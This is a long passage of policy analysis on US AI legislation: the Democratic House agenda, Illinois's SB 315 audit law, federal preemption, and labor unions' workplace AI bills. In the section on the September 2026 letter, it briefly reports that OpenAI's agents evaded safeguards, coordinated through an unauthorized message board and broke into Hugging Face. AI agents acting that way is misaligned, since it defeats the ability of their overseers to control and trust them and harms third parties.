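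By early December Jeffries had not announced a plan for AI. House Democrats had considered a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject, which could have spared a bill from passing through several committees. In October Jeffries declined to rule it out, but some incoming committee chairs then lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The House will formally settle such questions in the rules package it adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. Jeffries did announce a task force on December 3, but its subjects are corruption, accountability and litigation, according to his office's *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force* (2026).

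Without a select committee, the existing chairs will matter more. Beyer's bill went to Pallone's Energy and Commerce Committee. Lofgren is in line to chair the Science Committee and lists AI among her priorities. However, she told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*) that politics might make AI legislation "tricker" than bills on quantum computing or fusion.

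Two Democratic drafts, Lieu's testing and auditing bill and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, are competing for the middle ground. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft that Lieu and his colleagues rejected. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The two drafts now seem close enough to merge, since both would let states keep stricter laws.

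Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants much more. In September she circulated a letter asking President Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). The day after the election, she wrote that the party's first-day agenda "needs to be a pause on advanced AI development", along with regulation and a ban on superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reposted this with the word "Yes!"

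Casar and Ansari already have a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its pause as covering systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. No company could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release a new one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company planning to release such a model would have to cancel the release, and could not fine-tune the model to make it refuse dangerous requests.

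Casar responds to fears of losing to China by arguing that a pause would slow both countries, since Chinese developers train their models on American ones. He also wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty" with China, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. His argument about the pause is partly right, but Chinese companies also do their own research and would continue it. The bill's timing is also a problem because the president would decide how fast to staff the department. A president who disliked the pause could quickly appoint officials who would write weak rules, while one who neglected the department could make the pause last for years.

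Trump could also veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes if every House member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans, as well as 11 Republican senators. Investigations are easier because he can't veto them, and Democrats have promised many. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected such promises in the last week of November, but most concerned Nvidia's chief executive and the company's chip sales to China.

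## Independent audits: Daniel Didech, Illinois's SB 315 and the state authors acting together

Under California's and New York's laws, a large developer writes its own safety framework and reports on its own compliance. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to check those reports. Wiener and Bores both proposed yearly audits, but their bills became law without them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to enact a yearly audit requirement.

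### Didech and Edly-Allen

Daniel Didech is a lawyer and a lifelong resident of Buffalo Grove, a suburb north of Chicago. Illinois General Assembly's *Daniel Didech (D)* mentions an earlier job at Jewish Child & Family Services, where he advocated for children with special needs. He then ran a township government and entered the Illinois House in January 2019. He has no technical degree, but he has been vice chair of the House committee on cybersecurity and data. According to Vote Smart, he has also served since 2021 on the Uniform Law Commission. The commission drafts model statutes so that states can adopt matching rules, and serving on it is good preparation for adapting a law from two other states.

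Didech filed HB 4705, his combined bill on frontier safety and child protection, on January 29, 2026. It already included third-party audits (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*, 2026). Mary Edly-Allen, a state senator from Libertyville who has written many bills on schools, filed a Senate version five days later. She often cites social media as her reason for acting early. According to the Daily Herald, she said government got social media wrong and "cannot afford to get AI wrong".

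Didech argues that the dangers are no longer theoretical. At the signing, he mentioned a mass shooting inspired by AI and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). These examples show that people already misuse AI, but SB 315 deals with much larger disasters.

### How the bill passed

OpenAI and Anthropic began the year on opposite sides. OpenAI had initiated SB 3444, a bill by the Democratic senator Bill Cunningham that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. According to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026), a developer would have had to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or agree on requirements with a federal agency, and publish them with a transparency report. It would then have been liable for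 a catastrophe only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer would not have been liable, whereas SB 1047 would have required reasonable care.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the shield as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed Edly-Allen's version of Didech's bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the shield "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

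Legislators heard nearly four dozen AI bills in April and then negotiated in private with both companies, among others. On May 11, Edly-Allen filed the resulting compromise as an amendment to SB 315, a dormant bill from January 2025. It contained neither OpenAI's shield nor the child protection rules. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that Edly-Allen dropped her earlier bill because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks. Although SB 315 has no rules specifically about children, Didech said in a statement published by Emanuel “Chris” Welch's office that the finished law would make companies take responsibility for serious harm, "especially when it comes to protecting children".

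OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the compromise. Several trade groups, including TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, did not, and they objected mostly to the audits. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that this may soon be an ordinary sum in AI. He may be right, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor.

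John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, raised a better objection, that nothing in the first version would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Edly-Allen then added rules on auditors' qualifications and on protecting trade secrets. Other amendments delayed the framework and audit duties from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits under the act. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the nonprofit Secure AI and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency had requested the changes.

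The Senate passed the bill on May 21 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on May 27 by 110 to 0. Curran became a cosponsor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Didech replaced Speaker Welch as lead House sponsor only six days before the House vote. The negotiated text was therefore more Edly-Allen's work than his, but his own bill had included the audits since January.

On the evening the bill passed the House, Governor JB Pritzker promised to sign it, and he did so on July 6. Unlike Newsom and Hochul, he did not veto a first version or demand a new text after the vote. His administration probably got what it wanted earlier, through the emergency management agency's amendments. His decision was also easier because two other Democratic governors had signed similar laws and the two best-known AI companies supported this one. At the signing he said that many in Washington were "captive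 to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation.

### What an auditor checks

From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. The act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

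The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including documents the company published only with redactions. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act does not clearly give these officials a right to the unredacted report, and it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

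The audit in SB 315 covers only the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and misleading statements. Auditors do not have to check whether the company reported its safety incidents on time or protected its whistleblowers, although an assessment of internal controls might touch on both. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole act.

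A developer's transparency report is like the accounts a company prepares about itself, and the audit is like an outside accountant's check of them. A license would be more like the charter a bank needs before it can open. SB 315 does not give the auditor or the state the power to approve a model before its release.

The audit's main limit is that the company writes the framework the auditor applies. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged in an article republished by WTOP News that a company could do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. Vague frameworks make the problem worse. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a typical commitment: "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that a company had broken it.

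TechNet argued that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which come from fields such as accounting and hardly exist for AI safety. Didech answered, in Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. The audit's narrow scope supports him, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe. The delay until 2028 also gives auditors time to develop methods.

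### The test case under SB 315

Suppose the hypothetical company releases its model in early 2028. With $600 million in revenue, it must file a disclosure statement with the state, publish a framework, and summarize its tests for biological weapons risks when it releases the model. It does not have to wait for an audit, so customers could use the model for months before an auditor examines the tests.

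In the earlier test cases, the company could argue that its model only repeats what is in libraries, and few outsiders could check. Under SB 315, an auditor could read the full test results. The auditor must also check compliance with a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements the company made reasonably and in good faith. A conscientious auditor would therefore have to ask whether the library argument was reasonable. This is the audit's most valuable contribution, although a cautious auditor might decline to second-guess the company's scientists.

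If the company had promised in its framework to hold back such a model until its safeguards worked, the auditor should report the broken promise, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. Without such a promise, the auditor could truthfully certify that the company had complied. The act does not require the auditor to warn the state about a dangerous model, and the company could redact details of the danger from the published report to protect public safety. A company with $400 million in revenue would not need an audit.

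### What Illinois took from the other laws

California's SB 53 kept the disclosure parts of SB 1047, and Hochul replaced the RAISE Act's text with text based on SB 53. Edly-Allen and Didech could then choose between the California and New York versions.

| Part of SB 315 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk | California, as in New York |
| Framework describing how a company "approaches" risks | California; New York's wording is slightly stricter |
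| Whistleblower protection and an anonymous internal channel | California; New York's act has neither |
| Incident reports within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | New York |
| Disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs | New York, but with yearly renewal instead of every two years |
| Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | New York |
| Yearly independent audit | New in an enacted state law |

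New York's new office can require more disclosure than the state's act does. Illinois did not create a similar office, and its emergency management agency mainly collects reports and advises the legislature on changes. This makes SB 315 harder to update than New York's law, though it is stronger on audits and whistleblowers.

The three states have about a fifth of the US population, but legislators estimate they account for roughly 40 percent of the country's AI market. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that the states had created "essentially a national framework" without Congress. This was partly the industry's own strategy. OpenAI told Illinois senators in April that aligned state laws could help create a "de facto national direction of travel".

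### The federal threat

Congress could replace all three laws with a weaker federal one, or block them without replacing them. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. Republican leaders then tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill.

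President Trump responded with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and called for legislation to replace state rules with a national standard.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the federal government has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, and there is no federal frontier safety law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Pritzker signed SB 315 almost seven months later, despite what Levi and colleagues call the administration's "strong opposition" to state laws regulating AI developers. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states, but that is harder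 to observe.

Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast. He offered SB 53 as a national standard. Didech also prefers a federal approach in principle, but told NBC News that states had "no choice but to step in", as IAPP reports. In line with this position, SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law or rule, but only one that requires incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, a condition that does not bind Congress.

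Congress remains the more serious threat to state laws. The draft House bill of June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and the Senate proposal under negotiation that fall would also have overridden them. The Democrats' victory in November makes a simple ban on state laws unlikely. But a Democratic bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and preemption is the obvious concession to offer in exchange.

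### The case for one national standard

A developer cannot sensibly train a separate version of a frontier model for Illinois, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for the whole country, and voters in the other states have no say. Catastrophic risk is also a national problem, because a pandemic that starts with a model's help in one state will spread to others. The federal government has the intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and classified information needed to judge such a danger, and state emergency agencies do not.

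Separate laws also burden companies even when they mostly agree. After a serious incident, a company may have to notify three states under two different deadlines while still trying to contain the damage. Illinois's audits show how quickly the laws can diverge. Kudon complained that in the first year they broke the principle of three states following the same framework. TechNet's Jarrett Catlin warned senators that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" and that companies might stop operating there. Illinois's legislators accepted some of this reasoning, since SB 315 bars the state's cities from regulating frontier models.

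This is a strong argument for Congress to pass a good federal law, but a much weaker one for blocking state laws before it does, because that would leave the whole country without rules. The extra cost is also modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and most of the required documents are the same.

It is harder to say whether states should keep the power to go further once a federal standard exists. Lieu now wants to let them. The history of audit requirements supports him, because legislators in California and New York dropped them and legislators in Illinois found a version that could pass. A federal ceiling in 2025 would have prevented that. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, worries that "relatively modest" requirements could become the long-term norm. Preemption would make that more likely, unless Congress updated its standard more often than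 it usually updates technology laws.

### The September 2026 letter

On September 4, 2026, Wiener, Bores and Didech published a joint letter to the leading AI companies, which Gounardes and Edly-Allen also signed. They wrote it after reports on how OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also just introduced GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The legislators called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all", according to Wiener's office.

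They asked the companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, which they said should not replace state, federal or international action. The companies would negotiate limits on how fast they develop more powerful models, and independent third parties would verify that everyone kept to those limits until safety research caught up.

The request goes well beyond their own laws, none of which can slow a company down. It also addresses the problem Bores described when he defended the RAISE Act, that a company that takes more time on safety loses customers to one that doesn't. Without verification, each company would suspect the others of cheating. But competitors that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, and Hawley opposed the exemption that AI executives wanted. An agreement among American companies also would not bind Chinese developers.

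The state laws could make such a pact slightly harder to break. If a company wrote its pacing commitments on catastrophic risk into its published safety framework, breaking them could lead to a fine in California, and later in New York and Illinois. The company could still remove the commitments, but it would have to publicly explain why.

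## Labor unions as allies with their own agenda

Small nonprofit groups sponsored the first frontier safety bills, and unions with millions of members added their support. Unions don't usually campaign about AI disasters, though, and their own AI bills deal with firing, surveillance and layoffs.

A union can help a legislator by signing a letter, which requires almost nothing from the union; by lobbying for a bill, which takes staff time and uses up favors; or by endorsing the legislator in an election, which can bring volunteers and money. Unions that back a legislator's bill may still oppose the legislator's campaign. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) both backed Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2026 the federation and SEIU's California council backed his opponent for Congress.

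### The letters for SB 1047

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action listed five labor organizations among the bill's supporters but did not say why they backed it. The five were SEIU, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Iron Workers and the state labor federation.

SAG-AFTRA explained its support for SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom, which The Verge published in *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). The union described the bill's safeguards against biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but it argued from its members' experience. It wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because people had made fake pornography of performers and stolen their likenesses. AI had also been a major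 issue in the 2023 actors' strike. The union called the bill "a measured first step" and also posted a call for support on X.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, suspected that the actors mainly wanted to stop AI from copying their voices and taking their jobs, and would have backed almost any bill against AI. This is somewhat plausible, since SB 1047 would have done nothing about fake pornography or stolen voices. But SAG-AFTRA already had another bill on Newsom's desk to address those concerns. By late September he had signed two bills on digital replicas of performers, and a group of Hollywood artists, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, thanked him and asked him to sign SB 1047 too. They wrote, in a letter quoted by The Verge, that the safety bill "is not about protecting artists — it’s about protecting everyone".

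A joint letter published by NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to publish a general summary of their training data. Such a summary does not tell performers whether a company used their recordings, but SB 1047 did not address training data at all.

### What the bill offered workers

SB 1047's main benefit for workers was whistleblower protection. The Markup (2024) explains that existing law mostly protected people who reported violations of state law, so it did little for an employee who thought a model was dangerous but lawful. SB 1047 would have covered that employee too. Lawmakers expanded these provisions in June 2024, after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter about retaliation and Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign a nondisparagement agreement or lose their stock options.

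Staff of AI companies would have gained most, and around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Few of them were likely to belong to SEIU or the UFCW.

The bill would have given hospital cleaners and supermarket cashiers the same protection from catastrophe as everyone else, but no new rights at work. It had no rules on layoffs, surveillance or automated firing. A model that put a million people out of work without hurting anyone would not have caused a "critical harm" as the bill defined it.

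Suppose the invented company in the test case releases its model, and a customer in California uses it to replace 200 clerks. None of the frontier safety laws would give the clerks anything, even if the developer complied with every rule. But one of the laws that unions won in 2026 would at least require their employer to tell them before the layoff that technology was replacing them.

### The No Robo Bosses Act

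The unions' main AI bill in 2025 was SB 7, Jerry McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act. McNerney later wrote the law on voluntary checks of AI models. On October 3, 2025, four days after Newsom signed SB 53, the state federation and more than 30 other unions and advocacy groups asked him to sign SB 7 too. Their letter, published by the digital rights group EFF (2025), which also signed it, cites a survey in which 60 percent of managers said they used generative AI in decisions about their employees. The survey also found that a fifth of managers let software make final decisions without human input.

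SEIU's state council and the UFCW's western council had supported SB 1047 and also signed this letter. SAG-AFTRA and the Iron Workers did not sign it, but that doesn't mean they opposed the bill.

Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13. He said he shared McNerney's concerns, but that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. He also thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover part of the problem.

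In February 2026, national union leaders went to Sacramento and tied AI to presidential politics. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president and a former legislator, said that Newsom could not wait out his term and expect to avoid questions about AI and "Big Tech billionaires", according to the California State Senate's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*. According to a background paper for the event, quoted in a CalMatters column (2026), the AI industry "continues to proceed unchecked, without common sense guardrails in place". SB 53, which Newsom's office had praised for providing that kind of guardrail, had taken effect the month before, but the unions evidently did not think a law about catastrophic risk was enough.

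Newsom's spokesperson replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protects workers "without killing jobs or innovation". On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed four workplace bills that the federation had sponsored or co-sponsored. The most important, SB 947, is a second version of the No Robo Bosses Act. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, which also compares it with the vetoed bill.

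| Subject | SB 7, vetoed in October 2025 | SB 947, signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions affected | Nearly all, including hiring, promotion and job assignments | Discipline and firing |
| Workers | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice to workers | Usually before the employer uses the system | When the employer tells the worker of the decision |
| Human check | A reviewer must find corroborating evidence for discipline or firing | Much the same, if the employer relied mainly on the system |
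| Workers' access to data | A year of their own data, once a year | A description of their own data that the system used |

SB 947 bans employers from firing or disciplining someone based solely on software output. If an employer relies mainly on the software, a person has to check the result against other information, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses, and the employer may not use a result that fails this check. The law does not limit how many people a company may fire.

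Leaving out contractors weakened the bill where the unions had argued hardest for it. Their 2025 letter cited Amazon Flex drivers fired because of traffic jams and nurses on gig apps who lost access after falling ill. Companies usually treat such workers as contractors, so many of them will get little from the law.

The other three laws are narrower. When AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, SB 951 requires the advance notice that California employers already send to list the jobs affected, the tasks the employer is automating and the type of technology. This will produce useful evidence on how many jobs AI replaces, but an employer who sends the required notice can still go ahead with the layoff. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety, and AB 1331 restricts surveillance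 in workplace bathrooms.

Some unions got closer to protecting jobs directly. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists two other laws from that September. One, sponsored by the California Faculty Association, prohibits California State University from replacing its faculty with AI. The other requires public school employees and contractors to be people. Both protect workers who are already well organized. The state pays most of them, so it can promise not to replace them more easily than it can require the same of every private employer.

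The federation did far more for the workplace bills than for SB 1047. It sponsored the workplace bills, several jointly with the Teamsters, but no union sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53.

### Did the bills compete for Newsom's signature?

Newsom signed the actors' bills and vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 in 2025. If he wanted credit for regulating AI without angering too many companies, he might have chosen labor's bills one year and a safety bill the next.

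But this pattern is weak evidence. Newsom signed eight AI bills in 2025, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*, so he was not limiting himself to one. In September 2026 he signed both SB 947 and McNerney's bill on checking frontier models. No union leader or safety advocate seems to have accused the other side of taking its place.

Newsom treated safety bills and workplace bills in much the same way. He complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", and a year later he made nearly the same complaint about SB 7. Both legislators returned with narrower bills, which he signed within about a year of each veto. Both also dropped contractors from their bills' protections, in SB 53's whistleblower rules and SB 947's rules on firing. Newsom seems to have objected to the breadth of the earlier bills.

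They also shared an opponent in the California Chamber of Commerce, which had fought SB 1047 and, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Fear for the state's economy also affected both. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly committee that handles most AI bills, told a group of students that hurting the industry's profits would hurt California. She said she "wouldn’t want to be the governor who caused a recession", especially before a run for federal office (Lassen News' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom*).

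By the fall of 2026, the campaigns for workplace AI rules and frontier AI safety may have been helping each other. Newsom signed the workplace bills the day after AI executives signed President Trump's voluntary safety accord at the White House. In a speech, Liz Shuler, the president of the national AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, contrasted the accord's "self-regulation" with California's new laws. Distrust of the AI companies had grown that summer largely because of the Hugging Face attack, a frontier safety problem, and a union leader could use that distrust to argue for rules on firing and surveillance. But Shuler's speech is weak evidence of why Newsom signed the bills, and the unions' campaign had begun months before the attack.

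### The New York federation, the RAISE Act and Bores

The New York State AFL-CIO's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) covers more than 40 bills, from elevator inspections to hospital violence. It lists the RAISE Act under "Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use & Development", between a bill meant to prevent layoffs when public bodies adopt AI and one that makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers. The federation says the act protects against harm to "life, property, or economic damage". The entry suggests that the federation approved of the act, but it does not explain why the act is a union matter or what the federation did to get it passed.

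New York's law on government layoffs took effect on December 19, 2025, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act. This suggests that the two kinds of bill could coexist in the state.

The federation's support for Bores as a candidate was much clearer. Before the June 2026 primary, its president, Mario Cilento, called him "the union movement’s clear choice" and said Bores had passed bills that help working people, including some on "the negative impacts of AI". The New York State AFL-CIO (2026) issued the statement in response to the millions super PACs were spending against Bores. Cilento conceded that billionaires would always outspend workers, but promised thousands of volunteer hours.

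In Bores's race, unlike Wiener's, a labor federation cited the candidate's AI bills as a reason to vote for him, but it is hard to say how much the bills mattered. Bores also had a degree in labor relations and a family story about a lockout, and opposing billionaires is a natural cause for a union. He was not the obvious choice on workplace AI. Micah Lasher, who beat him, had written bills on AI in hiring and the effect of AI on jobs, and Bores had often voted against them as too broad. The federation apparently cared less about those votes than about his whole record or the people attacking him. Its affiliates also make their own endorsements, so Cilento could not speak for every union member in the district.

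### Why most of labor preferred Connie Chan

Wiener's trouble with unions began with housing. In 2020 the state federation, then called the California Labor Federation, withdrew its endorsement of his State Senate campaign after he refused to add worker protections to SB 899, a bill to let churches and colleges build housing on their land. 48 Hills' *California Labor Federation drops Wiener endorsement* (2020) describes the building trades as furious. Four years later the federation supported SB 1047, so it was willing to judge the bill separately from Wiener.

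For the 2026 race it endorsed Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor who had chaired the city's budget committee and fought cuts to union jobs. By May she was advertising support from 35 unions, according to Mission Local (2026). The table lists the main union endorsements in her contest with Wiener.

| Candidate | Unions and labor federations | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|
| Connie Chan | California Federation of Labor Unions, San Francisco Labor Council, San Francisco building trades council, California Teachers Association, National Nurses United, SEIU California | City jobs and services, taxes on the rich, health care, labor standards in housing |
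| Scott Wiener | California Conference of Carpenters, National Union of Healthcare Workers; SEIU California until April 2026 | Housing construction, insurance coverage for mental health care |

SEIU California first endorsed both candidates, then dropped Wiener in April because he opposed Proposition D, a San Francisco tax on companies whose chief executive earns 100 times as much as a typical employee. Unions had put the measure on the ballot to avoid layoffs in a city with a $650 million deficit, but Wiener thought it would drive businesses away. Gilman (2026), in *SEIU California un-endorses Scott Wiener for Congress*, reports that SEIU's San Francisco local of government and health workers had never wanted to endorse him, because of his housing bills and his reluctance to call Israel's actions in Gaza a genocide. Locals elsewhere in California had outvoted it, citing his work on the budget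 and transportation. Neither side's reported reasons included AI.

Many construction unions want housing bills to require a "skilled and trained" workforce, which in practice favors graduates of union apprenticeships. Larry Mazzola Jr., the president of the San Francisco building trades council, accused Wiener in 2024 of trying to remove this requirement from his bills. The Carpenters instead co-sponsored SB 423, Wiener's 2023 housing bill, which has wage and health care standards but relies less on apprenticeship rules. Mike Casey, who leads the San Francisco Labor Council, complained to Mission Local (2026) that Wiener was "pitting one set of unions against another". The building trades lent Chan their secretary-treasurer, Rudy Gonzalez, to run her campaign.

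Wiener had some labor support besides the Carpenters. The National Union of Healthcare Workers endorsed him for his laws on mental health coverage. Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers, surprised many allies by choosing him over Chan (Mission Local (2026)).

The unions that endorsed Chan were slow to spend money supporting her. They had given little more than $200,000 by the end of March, and by mid-May a super PAC supporting her had raised about $650,000, nearly all from them. Most local unions have to go through their national union's fund to spend on a federal race, and national unions were more interested in winning seats from Republicans. Some local leaders may also have preferred to keep a reliable ally at City Hall. An endorsement is worth more to a candidate than a letter, but a union can also give one without spending much.

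### Construction work and data centers

Construction unions have a reason to like the AI boom that SEIU doesn't. AI companies spend enormous sums on data centers, and building them takes electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers. One might expect a union whose members depend on this work to oppose anything that slows the industry down.

So far, the frontier safety laws haven't forced construction unions to choose between AI safety and jobs. They regulate how developers test and document their models, and none of them limits the building or power use of data centers. The Iron Workers could support SB 1047 without giving up any jobs. A moratorium on data centers, which Lasher supports, would put construction unions in conflict with people who want to slow AI down. The pause on advanced AI that Casar and Ansari propose might do the same, since companies that cannot train new models have less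 need for new buildings. If champions of frontier safety move from disclosure toward limits on development, they will probably lose some of these unions' support.

In San Francisco, the building trades disagreed with Wiener over housing, not data centers. Gonzalez said the trades would not have supported Chan if she were "anti-development", which fits with their wanting construction work in general.

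### What the champions say about jobs

Blumenthal has been the most worried about jobs. At his first AI hearing, in May 2023, he called job loss his biggest nightmare, but the licensing framework he published that September had no section on it. S. 2938, his later bill with Hawley, would have federal testers look for serious damage to labor markets, among other harms, and report their findings to Congress. The bill offers no help to workers who have already lost their jobs.

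Bores regards jobs as a separate problem and has proposed changes to the tax code to address it. Neither version of the RAISE Act has a rule on employment. Keeping jobs out of a safety bill makes sense if the two problems need different remedies, since a plan to prevent a biological attack cannot help a laid-off clerk.

Wiener defended SB 1047 mostly on public safety grounds. In his statement on the veto, he did not mention job losses, and he thanked Hollywood, women's groups and youth activists but not labor. He has spoken about workers much more when discussing housing. In a statement welcoming labor's growing support for SB 423, he said the bill would extend wage and health care protections to more construction workers, and that its labor protections were "written by and for workers" (California State Senate).

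Legislators had a practical reason to keep jobs out of these bills. A frontier safety bill directly regulates a handful of AI developers, but a bill on automated firing or layoffs affects every large employer in the state and brings them all into the fight. SB 1047 already had many opponents. But unions had little of their own at stake in it. Don Beyer's latest disclosure bill, which SAG-AFTRA endorsed, at least requires a summary of training data. Wiener and Bores offered unions few such benefits.

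## Opposition from Democrats close to the technology industry, and the authors' answers

In 2024, prominent California Democrats asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 while unions were writing to him in support of it. Most of these Democrats sat in Congress, had no vote on the bill, and rarely commented on state legislation.

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. On August 15 she and seven other House members asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The other seven were Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Khanna, Lofgren and Eshoo represented Silicon Valley, but the other five were from San Diego, Elk Grove, and Los Angeles and Orange counties (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

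Khanna also issued his own statement. He agreed that AI needed legislation, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), but thought the bill would be ineffective.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". According to The Voice of San Francisco, she referred people to Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who later helped lead Newsom's working group. Some people suspected an electoral motive, because Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi said her opposition had nothing to do with elections, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

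London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener, came out against the bill on August 26, two days before the Assembly vote. She wanted more consultation and no "unnecessary bureaucracy". Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters* reported that her office could not be reached to explain what bureaucracy she meant. The August amendments had already removed the planned state office from the bill.

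### Was the science ready?

In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standardized tests for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a catastrophe, and the bill relied on federal guidance that did not exist yet. She saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties but plenty that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people.

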